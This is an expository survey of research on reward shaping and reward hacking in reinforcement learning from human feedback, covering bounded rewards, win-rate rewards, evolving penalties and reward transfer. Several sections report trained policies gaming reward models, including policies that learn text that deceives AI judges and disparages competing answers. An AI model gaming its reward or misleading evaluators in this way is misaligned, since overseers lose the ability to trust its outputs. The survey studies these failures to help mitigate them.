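Suppose a reward model gives 6 to a good answer and 9 to an answer full of impressive but meaningless words, and a reference answer to the same prompt scores 5. Subtracting the reference score turns the 6 and 9 into 1 and 4. Halving those gives 0.5 and 2. Applying the logistic function $\sigma$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, to 1 and 4 gives 0.73 and 0.98. The meaningless answer still scores higher in each case because these changes all preserve the order of the scores.

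Subtracting a reference removes an error that affects every answer to a prompt equally, such as a tendency to overrate anything about medicine. The baseline proof implies that such an error would not have changed the average update anyway. Rescaling changes how much the score counts relative to the KL penalty, and GRPO's rescaling can magnify noise when the answers in a group have similar scores.

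Bounding can limit hacking because it shrinks the reward gap between the two answers. Suppose the starting policy writes one meaningless answer for every 99 good ones, and $\beta=0.5$. By the formula for the optimal policy, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds of the meaningless answer by $e^6$, or about 400, so the trained policy writes it 80 percent of the time. The logistic function reduces the gap to 0.25, which keeps the share below 2 percent.

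Making $\beta$ twelve times larger would have the same effect on this pair, but it would hold back every other improvement just as much. With the logistic function, going from the reference's score to one point above it still adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from four points above to five adds only 0.01. Bounding therefore suits reward models whose errors lie mostly among the highest scores. Near the reference, it shrinks deserved gains as well as undeserved ones.

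### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several such changes with their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR). Its training reward is

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y^{\text{ref}}_m)\big),$$

where the reference answers $y^{\text{ref}}_m$ come from the starting policy. Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that the answer beats a reference answer, so PAR is an estimated win rate against a fixed opponent. The researchers used ten reference answers per prompt, but one worked about as well.

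They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The reward model picked the better answer in about 70 percent of test pairs. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which takes its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the reward. After each policy had trained for one pass through the data, another language model compared its answers with the starting model's. The table shows the win rates, adjusted for answer length. In the table, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards.

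| Method | Training reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | $r$ | 0.1% |
| Running standardization | $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.03% |
| Clipping | $r$, limited to between $\mu-s$ and $\mu+s$ | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{85})$, where $r_{85}$ is the 85th percentile of reference scores | 47.6% |
| Min-max scaling | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$, with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
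| PAR | average of $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | 70.8% |

Training on unshaped rewards led to severe hacking. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, for example, a policy produced a nonsensical string of technical words. Running standardization, which makes each reward relative to other recent rewards, did no better. Subtracting a reference and rescaling therefore gave no protection here without a bound on the reward.

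Clipping also failed to prevent reward hacking. It limits each reward, but the limits rise with the policy's average reward. If rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 1. Once the average reaches 3, with the same standard deviation, the ceiling is 4, so the policy can keep increasing its reward. The log-sigmoid reward has a fixed ceiling, but it levels off later than PAR because its reference point is higher, which may explain its weaker result.

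Min-max scaling did almost as well as PAR. Its scale also moves, but each new record score widens the range, so a point of reward counts for less relative to the KL penalty. Some of its success may therefore come from an effectively stronger penalty. This fits another of Fu and colleagues' experiments, in which raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate without any shaping. Capping the raw reward at a fixed value had a similar effect. During a second pass through the training data, the win rate with min-max scaling declined, while PAR's stayed high.

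Centering rewards does not prevent hacking by itself, but it matters when the centered rewards are then bounded. Applying the logistic function to raw scores worked much worse than PAR with a single reference answer. The researchers think this is because centered rewards start near zero, where the curve is steepest and learning is fastest. Centering also helps because Bradley-Terry scores contain a free constant for each prompt. If two answers to one prompt score 0 and 1, the logistic function leaves a gap of 0.23. If the constant for another prompt shifts the same pair to 5 and 6, the gap is 0.004, and the difference has almost no effect on training. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt cancels the constant, so the bound takes effect at the same distance above the reference for every prompt.

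The bound can also be set without a reference answer. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) describes a reward for image generators that rises one for one with the score while the score is well below a target level, and flattens smoothly above that level. This works only if the target means roughly the same thing for every prompt, which comparisons within prompts do not guarantee.

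The contrast between 0.1 and 70.8 percent overstates what PAR adds to a well-run project. Both figures were measured after a fixed amount of training with a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.005), when unshaped training had already collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of the best version saved during training. PAR mainly gives developers more time to stop training before the policy deteriorates.

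PAR also keeps rewarding higher scores after they become unreliable. The reward model's predicted win rates stopped tracking the judge's once they exceeded about 80 percent, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. At that score, the logistic curve still has almost two thirds of its maximum slope. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states more generally that reducing the pressure to optimize does not repair an unreliable reward. Averaging the weights of five reward models can change how answers rank, and in Fu's comparison it achieved a win rate of 60.7 percent without reshaping.

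### Why GRPO benefits less

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between PAR and unshaped rewards on another dataset with four base models. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with the unshaped reward, while training with PAR stayed stable. Under GRPO, the differences were smaller. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with the unshaped reward and ended near 62 percent with PAR, so PAR reduced the hacking without preventing it. Qwen3-4B's final win rate was slightly higher with the unshaped reward, at 84 percent, than with PAR, at 81 percent.

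The researchers attribute this to the critic. Extreme rewards make a critic's predictions unstable, and GRPO has no critic. Another likely reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes most of the bounding. Suppose four answers score 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 points above the reference. PAR compresses them into a range of 0.005, and in PPO such small differences would have little effect compared with the KL penalty. GRPO scales them back up to advantages of −1.53, −0.20, 0.62 and 1.11, compared with −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 without PAR. The experiments do not separate the two explanations, but running PAR with a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean would help.

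### Replacing scores with win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this same division for reward hacking in image generation. They trained FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using groups of eight images per prompt. With either HPSv2 or UnifiedReward, two reward models that score images one at a time, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours, and image quality collapsed around step 160. UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark images.

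The paper attributes this drift to an *illusory advantage*, in which images for the same prompt receive almost identical scores and dividing by the scores' standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. The paper's method, Pref-GRPO, instead has a judge compare every pair of images in the group and rewards each image with the share of comparisons it wins. The resulting images no longer drifted towards these styles.

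However, Pref-GRPO changes the judge as well as the reward format, so the researchers also tested an intermediate version. It keeps UnifiedReward as the judge but converts its scores into win rates by checking which image in each pair scored higher. The table shows the results on UniGenBench, which tests how well images match their prompts.

| Training reward | UniGenBench |
|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 |
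| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from the new pairwise judge | 69.46 |

Pref-GRPO gained 5.84 points over ordinary scores, but only 0.70 of those points came from converting the scores into win rates. The rest came with the new judge. The conversion also substantially reduced the drift towards dark images, which is better evidence that the reward format affects hacking.

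The illusory advantage does not explain this well, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight images score from 3.00 to 3.07 in steps of 0.01, the best gets an advantage of 1.53. Converting the scores into win rates spreads them from 0 to 1, but the best image's advantage is still 1.53. The conversion matters when one score is far from the rest. If the top image scores 3.50 and the others 3.00 to 3.06, its advantage falls from 2.63 with scores to 1.53 with win rates. Win rates therefore limit the advantage of outliers, which could have reduced the drift if the darkest images had unusually high scores. One could test the researchers' explanation more directly by keeping the scores and dropping the division, as Li and colleagues did for chat.

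In the final comparison, images from the Pref-GRPO model scored higher on UnifiedReward (3.26) than images from the model trained to maximize UnifiedReward (3.14). This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Pref-GRPO works by restraining optimization, since optimizing that score less would more naturally lead to a lower score.

Wang and colleagues also reversed a random 10 percent of the pairwise verdicts during training, and the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. A consistent preference for dark images in the verdicts would do more harm than random errors.

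*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) likewise replaces scores with ranks on a scale from 0 to 1, and acknowledges that relative advantages can diverge from absolute correctness. For answers that a program can check, it instead keeps the right-or-wrong score and adds a bounded adjustment based on rank. If the adjustment is small enough, a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one, however well it is written.

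### The same judge with a different question

The best test of the reward format keeps the judge fixed and varies only the question it is asked. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report a preliminary experiment of this kind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge, and used the known correct answers only to measure progress. In the standard setup, the judge decided whether a single solution was correct, and the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. When the reward came from the judge's preferences between solutions instead, the policy hacked it faster than in a judgment-matched baseline that assessed solutions one at a time. The judge preferred some solutions for reasons other than correctness.

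This is expected given the earlier finding that comparisons make AI judges more sensitive to style. A policy that is right 70 percent of the time produces two right or two wrong solutions in at least 58 percent of pairs. If the judge must name a winner in these pairs, it has to rely on some feature other than correctness, and training then reinforces that feature.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that comparisons did not prevent hacking either. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some judges scored single answers from 0 to 9, and others picked the better of two. Judges that did not reason before giving a verdict led to severe hacking in both formats, even though the pairwise judge agreed with the large model on 90 percent of test pairs.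 The two formats required separately trained judges, so this is a looser comparison of the formats than Kenton's.

Policies trained with judges that did reason first learned to write text that misled judges instead of helping the user, again in both formats. The large model also rated these policies highly, which made the problem seem solved, and their text fooled a different judge on a public benchmark. With the pairwise judge, some of the text worked by making the competing answer look worse, which is possible only when a judge compares answers.

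A further experiment, in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), measured the accuracy of verdicts rather than hacking. It had the same language models score, rank and compare attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. When one craft had crashed and the other had not, the models' rankings were essentially perfect. When two attempts were nearly equal, every format was close to chance; changing the format cannot supply information that the judge doesn't have.

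Kenton and colleagues had more success when they gave the judge more information. In their main experiment, a second copy of the policy criticized each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic, and then stayed roughly steady instead of falling. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques.

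### Distrusting fragile advantages

Some newer defences try to identify which of the reward model's judgments are likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage.

A typical reward model computes a list of features $h$ for each answer and combines them with weights $w$ into a score. If $\bar h$ is the average of the group's features, the smallest change in $w$ that flips the sign of answer $j$'s advantage has the size

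$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets how much error to allow for. Suppose two answers have advantages of 0.5 and 0.1, and both have features at a distance of 2 from the average. Then $\Delta$ is 0.25 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the advantage of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3 and the advantage of 0.1 becomes −0.1. The method therefore reduces the influence of some judgments and reverses the least certain ones.

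The researchers tested SignCert-PO using a stronger model as a stand-in for true quality. When they trained the small model Pythia 1B to summarize posts, its win rate against human-written summaries was 60 percent with SignCert-PO and 21 percent with a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group's mean. SignCert-PO had the best result in five of six settings. In the sixth, it scored 66 percent, about the same as that version of GRPO, while a rival method reached 78 percent. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When the penalty was very small, quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

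A small $\Delta$ identifies near-ties but is less suited to identifying confident mistakes, because an answer with a badly inflated score also tends to have a large advantage. Ono and colleagues point out that such a mistake also affects the rest of the group. If three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0 but the reward model gives the worst one a 6, the group's mean rises from 1 to 3. Both better answers then have negative advantages, even though their scores are correct.

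### Penalties that evolve during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for confident mistakes directly. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores and describes any undesirable habit the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then checks each new answer for the habits on the current list. The training reward is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each habit found. A habit drops off the list once it no longer appears in the sampled answers.

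The method, Dynalize, was tested on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in two tasks. The results are averages over the last quarter of training, measured on tests not used in the reward.

| Task | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical counseling (MindEval) | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 56.0 | 60.8 |

The penalties also raised the best result during training, from 3.69 to 3.92 in counseling and from 58.9 to 62.1 in writing, so they did more than delay a decline. Unlike subtracting, rescaling or bounding, a penalty can change which answer ranks first. If an answer with a listed habit leads by 0.3, the penalty puts it 0.2 behind.

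Finding the habits in advance would be difficult. The researchers retrained the reward model on its original 30,000 or so pairs plus about 15,000 that targeted the discovered habits, then trained a new policy on the retrained model's scores alone. The new policy also hacked the reward model, mostly through different habits. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test pairs (78.5 and 78.6 percent), so the hacking could not be predicted from their accuracy.

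### Flaws that a whole group shares

Baldo and colleagues subtracted the group's mean reward in all their runs, but making rewards relative in this way did not prevent reward hacking. With the reward model alone, about 60 percent of counseling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Comparisons within a group can produce a reward-hacking habit but cannot remove it once every answer has it. Suppose the reward model overrates stories that contain "galactic" by 1 point. If half of a group's 16 stories contain the word, the mean rises by 0.5, so those stories gain 0.5 in advantage and the others lose 0.5. Once all 16 contain it, the error cancels, and training no longer pushes towards or away from "galactic". Deducting 0.5 from all 16 stories would also leave every advantage unchanged, so a penalty must be applied while some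 answers still lack the habit.

The group's average win rate is always one half, so it cannot reveal the problem either. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked policies trained on win rates by comparing their answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. This showed that the policy whose judge did not reason had declined. The policy whose judge did reason appeared to improve, because its misleading text also deceived the model that decided the winner. Comparison with a fixed opponent reveals a decline only if the evaluator can recognize it, and the researchers found the deception in this case by reading the answers themselves.

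## Do rewards learned from comparisons carry over to new prompts, people and tasks?

A reward that ranks the answers to one prompt correctly can still fail when a developer uses it for something else. Four common uses need more than a correct ranking:

| Use | What the reward needs besides the right order |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether any answer is good enough to show | A zero that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones |
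| Comparing answers to different prompts | A zero and a unit that all prompts share |
| Adding several rewards, such as helpfulness and safety | A unit that the rewards share |
| Reusing a reward where the available actions or their effects differ | The value of each step, not just of whole sequences |

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't guarantee that the learned reward will carry over to new prompts, people or tasks. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged, so they can't determine that constant, and the reward's scale depends on how noisy the judges are. Suppose answer A scores 1.5 higher than answer B on a helpfulness reward and 1 lower on a safety reward. The sum favours A by 0.5. If the safety judges had been half as noisy, a Bradley-Terry model would have put the same difference in safety at 2, and the sum would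 favour B by 0.5.

### Is any answer good enough?

One way to learn a zero is to let judges reject every answer. Economists call this an *outside option*. Take two new prompts, C and D, with two answers each, and define an answer's reward as the log odds that a judge accepts it rather than rejecting it:

| | Rewards | Judges who would accept each answer | Judges who prefer the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
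| Prompt C | 1.2 and 0.3 | 77% and 57% | 71% |
| Prompt D | −0.5 and −1.4 | 38% and 20% | 71% |

The gap between the two answers is 0.9 for both prompts, so ordinary comparisons cannot reveal any difference between C and D. Yet most judges would accept either answer to C and reject either answer to D.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model on such choices. The probability that a judge picks answer $i$ from a set is

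$$P(y_i\mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}},$$

where the 1 belongs to rejection, whose reward is zero by definition. Adding a constant to all the answers' rewards would change the predicted rate of rejection, which is 18 percent for C and 54 percent for D when judges see both answers. The data therefore determine the constant.

The zero set by an outside option means "just acceptable for this prompt", and judges may demand more of a factual answer than of a poem. Comparing an answer with the outside option can therefore show that the answer is good enough without showing how its value compares with that of an answer to another prompt.

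The zero also depends on keeping the rejections in their natural proportion. If a developer discards half of them to balance the data, every reward rises by $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the better answer to D moves from −0.5 to +0.19. If the developer discards them all, the data no longer determine the zero. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark that neither answer was valid, but Rho and Lee point out that the developers used this label only to remove pairs from the data.

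Even with a well-placed zero, a reward model makes mistakes, and choosing the highest of many scores tends to find them. If each bad answer has a 2 percent chance of scoring above zero, at least one of 32 bad answers will do so 48 percent of the time. Rho and Lee's method, best of mini-N, therefore raises the threshold as the number of answers grows. It chooses the threshold $\tau_N$ for $N$ answers so that

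$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0),$$

where $F(r)$ is the share of answers to difficult prompts that score at most $r$. The best of $N$ answers to such a prompt is then no more likely to pass than a single answer was with a threshold of zero. In their experiment, the system wrote 16 answers and stopped if the best scored above 0.599. Otherwise it wrote 16 more and required 0.748. If nothing passed, it could decline to answer or refer the user to a person.

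The test used film reviews and a very small Gemma model. Continuations counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated them positive enough, and the same classifier stood in for the human judges. Compared with taking the best of 32 answers, the raised thresholds cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, but they also cut the share of acceptable answers that passed from 95.4 to 65.7 percent. With a threshold of zero for both batches, the average time fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but there were 225 false acceptances.

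All three versions used the same learned zero, so the 70 percent reduction in false acceptances measures the effect of a stricter threshold, not of the outside option. A fairer test of the outside option would compare it with ordinary Bradley-Terry scores combined with a carefully tuned threshold.

The formula also makes odd predictions for long lists. If judges see two answers, each with a reward of −1.4, it predicts that they reject both 67 percent of the time. With twenty such answers, the predicted chance that they reject all of them falls to 17 percent, because each answer adds to the sum in the denominator. Judges who dislike all the answers for the same reason would be unlikely to accept one just because there are more of them.

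*ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) avoids this in a small model that picks one option from a list, such as the right queue for a support ticket, or picks none. An option with fit $a\ge0$ gets the weight $e^{a/T}-1$, where $T$ is a constant, so options that do not fit at all get no weight, however many there are.

In Marín's tests, however, most of the benefit came from training on lists with no correct option, rather than from the formula. These lists made up at least 30 percent of the training set. A model that learned "none" as one more category made as many correct decisions as the model with a fixed zero, which was only slightly better at separating lists with a correct option from lists without one.

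The tests also show that a model can be better than another at ranking options but worse at abstaining when none is correct. When a correct option existed, ZeroPoint ranked it first in 43.8 percent of cases, compared with 58.4 percent for a larger model, Strands Decider 2B. When no correct option existed, ZeroPoint wrongly chose one in 31.8 percent of cases and Strands Decider in 39.3 percent.

### Comparing answers across prompts

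Reward models trained only on comparisons still give some prompts higher scores than others, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found these differences useful for selecting training examples. But they also found that on HelpSteer2, a later dataset, people's average ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt, while differences between prompts made up 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six reward models' scores. Much of the variation between prompts therefore reflects something other than the quality that people reported.

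Thresholds also carried over poorly to a new dataset. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30 percent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half, but 46 to 60 percent in HelpSteer2. Some of this increase may be justified, since the answers and the raters were different.

Ratings can supply the missing information about prompts. The reward model that learned each prompt's average rating had selected better answers than one that did not. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski shuffled the averages among the prompts, this advantage disappeared, and the selected answers were rated 0.11 points lower than with the correct averages. The benefit therefore came from knowing which prompts had good answers, not from adding a term to the training loss. It is not yet clear whether better selection produces better models. A preliminary test found no difference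 between models fine-tuned on answers selected with the original scores and those fine-tuned on answers selected after subtracting each prompt's average.

### When actions have different effects

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from an agent's behaviour. Developers might, for example, watch drivers on a test track and then use the inferred reward to train a system for city streets, where the same actions have different effects. But behaviour in one environment can fit several rewards, which can favour different actions in another environment.

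Suppose a driver reaches a fork where the north road leads to a café and the south road to a petrol station, and usually goes north. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | North road | South road | Café | Petrol station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver likes the café | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| The driver likes the north road | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the driver likes the café or the north road, the trip north is worth 2 in total and the trip south is worth 1. Then roadworks swap the destinations. The trip north is still worth 2 if the driver likes the north road, but if the driver likes the café, it is now worth 1 and the trip south 2, so the driver should go south. As in the transfer tests with people, the difference shows only when the options change. Asking the driver to compare whole trips would help only if the comparisons included trips that the old layout did not allow, such as taking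 the north road to the petrol station.

Researchers usually pick one of the possible rewards by a convention. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the general form as

$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s),$$

which fixes the average reward in each situation $s$ under a chosen *anchor policy* $\mu$. A common special case gives one action in every situation a reward of zero. At the café and the petrol station, the driver's only action is to stop, so this convention makes both stops worth zero. If taking the south road is the zero action at the fork, the north road gets a reward of 1. The fitted reward then recommends going north after the swap, even if the driver only ever wanted the café. The convention was harmless in the original environment because it did not change the predicted behaviour there.

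Hao and colleagues take the convention as given and ask how estimation errors spread. The obvious method estimates the reward in the old environment, then uses it to find a policy for the new one. Their method solves the equations for both environments together. Small errors in solving the old environment's equations have only a second-order effect on the result, so halving such an error roughly quarters its effect. Experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator supported this. But with unlimited data, both methods arrive at the same reward, so neither can correct a badly chosen convention.

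Rust's 1987 model of bus replacement, an early example from economics, also sets a reward to zero by convention, and its estimated replacement cost depends on this choice. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) covers policy values under such conventions when researchers know that the true reward satisfies them. Researchers can't learn this from the observed behaviour, so they need other information, for example that a particular action costs nothing.

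### People and tasks with different scales

Suppose two annotators rate random samples from the same set of answers. One gives an average of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the other gives an average of 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The samples are alike, so the annotators probably use the scale differently, and it makes sense to rescale each person's ratings by their own mean and standard deviation. If the first annotator had instead received mostly excellent answers, the same rescaling would turn a deserved 4.5 into an average score.

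Rescaling can also erase a real difference in importance. For a blind user, an answer that a screen reader cannot read may be 5 points worse than one it can. A sighted user may find the same formatting 0.5 points worse. Dividing by each user's own spread makes these differences equal, so a policy that has to trade them off would treat a mild dislike as seriously as a barrier to reading the answer.

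*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* introduces P-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that applies this kind of rescaling during training, using each preference group's past rewards. The paper argues that ordinary GRPO favours the majority because some users' preferences are easier to satisfy and so earn higher rewards. But each prompt includes the user's preferences, so GRPO already compares an answer only with others written for the same user. By the baseline proof, the choice of mean hardly affects the average update. The main change is that P-GRPO divides by the spread of rewards across a whole preference group instead of the spread among one prompt's answers, so prompts whose answers vary more than usual in reward count for more.

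The paper's worked example doesn't distinguish the two methods either. For three preference groups in which answers succeed 90, 10 and 50 percent of the time, the paper calculates that GRPO's advantages have average sizes of 0.6, 0.6 and 1. P-GRPO gives the same numbers if all the prompts in a preference group are equally hard.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with P-GRPO predicted which film a user would watch next with 75.7 percent accuracy, up from 71.9 percent with GRPO ($p=0.009$). A rival personalization method reached 75.3 percent, but its accuracy differed by 23 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served preference groups, compared with 11 for P-GRPO. Assigning users to groups at random removed the gain, so it depends on the groups reflecting real differences in preference. However, the reward was mainly whether the model named the right film, which means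 the same thing for every user. The result therefore shows that the new normalization can help training, but not that it can reconcile people who use different scales.

Tasks can also differ in scale. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a language model trained to write machine learning programs. One task may measure accuracy and another log loss, for which lower is better. Leaderboard records could be used to put every task on a scale from 0 to 1, but leaderboard scores often span a much wider range than the scores of the model's current programs. If the losses on a leaderboard run from 0.2 to 10, programs with losses of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.50 get nearly equal rewards of 0.978, 0.974 and 0.969.

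The training therefore uses a moving range for each task. The best score so far gets a reward of 1. The reward falls to 0 at a score worse than the 16th-best by a quarter of the gap between the 16th-best and the best. If the best loss is 0.42 and the 16th-best is 0.50, the three programs now get 1, 0.7 and 0.2. If later programs bring the best loss to 0.30 and the 16th-best to 0.38, the range ends at 0.40, and the reward for the program with a loss of 0.42 drops from 1 to 0. The rewards cannot measure progress, then, but this matters little if the developer also keeps the raw scores.

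Giving every task the same reward range is reasonable for a contest in which all tasks count equally. It would be a mistake for tasks that differ in importance, such as screening for cancer and recommending films, because the best program for each would earn the same reward.

The stretching may also have less effect than it seems to. To compute advantages, the algorithm weights each program by $e^{\beta r}$ and adjusts $\beta$ so that the weights are equally concentrated in every group. If the rewards are spread twenty times as widely, $\beta$ becomes twenty times smaller and the advantages stay the same. Unless the developers apply an optional exponent to the rewards, the moving range therefore affects the advantages only by turning scores outside it into zeros or ones.

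### Circumstances that should change a reward

An answer's reward should depend partly on the user's circumstances. An explanation of why the sky is blue may be excellent for a physicist and useless for a five-year-old. But if the circumstances stay fixed, an answer's reward should not change when the other answers shown with it are replaced.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving the reward model the relevant circumstances as part of its input. The paper borrows a term from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. It argues that most comparisons between chatbot answers ask for non-basic judgments. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. A judge who doesn't know has to guess,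 and the guess affects the learned reward.

They show that the error in an estimated reward gap has two parts. If $\Delta_c$ is the true gap in the user's context $c$, $\hat\Delta_c$ is the reward model's estimate for that context, and $\hat c$ is the context that the model assumes, then

$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|\le|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|+|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

Suppose the true gap between two answers is 2. The model would estimate 1.5 for the right context, but its estimate is based on the wrong one and comes out at 0.5, an error of 1.5. Stating the context would reduce the error to 0.5, which comes from scoring the answers incorrectly.

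To test whether reward models use context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses in another context. In one example, two students need an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, but one needs nutritional facts and the other needs economics. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model was right 51 percent of the time without the context, about chance, and 86.7 percent with it. Training on such reversals raised its accuracy with context to 98.5 percent. These examples were meant to be easy once the context was known. On a harder dataset from another research group, the same training raised accuracy from 67.9 to 78.7 percent, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 68.7 percent.

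However, stating the context doesn't fix the zero point of the reward scale. If judges only compare answers to the same prompt in the same context, adding a constant to all the rewards for any one combination of prompt and context doesn't change the predicted preferences.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) presents a method for teaching robots that does compare across contexts. It starts from the observation that a change in circumstances often alters how much a feature matters without altering what the person values. For example, a robot can pass directly over a cold stove but should avoid a hot one, although its owner cares equally about safety in both cases.

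Their method first learns a *calibrated feature*, which adjusts a measurement such as distance from the stove to the situation. For illustration, let $d$ be the distance and $h$ the heat, both between 0 and 1, and let the calibrated feature be $1-h(1-d)$. Suppose safety has a weight of 3 and the direct route saves effort worth 1. The direct route passes the stove at $d=0.2$ and a detour at $d=0.9$. With the stove at full heat, the detour gains $3\times(0.9-0.2)=2.1$ in safety, which is more than the extra effort of 1, so the robot should take it. With the stove off, the calibrated feature is 1 on both routes, so the robot should go straight even though the weight on safety is still 3.

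To learn these features, the robot shows a person two situations and asks which one better respects a single concern, such as keeping liquids away from a laptop. One situation might have a full mug near the laptop and the other an empty mug. The person can also call the two equal. Because the questions span different contexts, the resulting scores share a scale. The robot then learns how much weight to give each feature from ordinary preferences, and can reuse the calibrated features when a new task or person requires different weights.

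With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as earlier multi-task methods to reach the same accuracy on new rewards, not counting the questions used beforehand to learn the features. In a study with 12 people, participants taught the robot their own contextual preferences. Someone still has to supply the basic features, and it is easier to specify the distance to a stove than what makes a chatbot's answer helpful.
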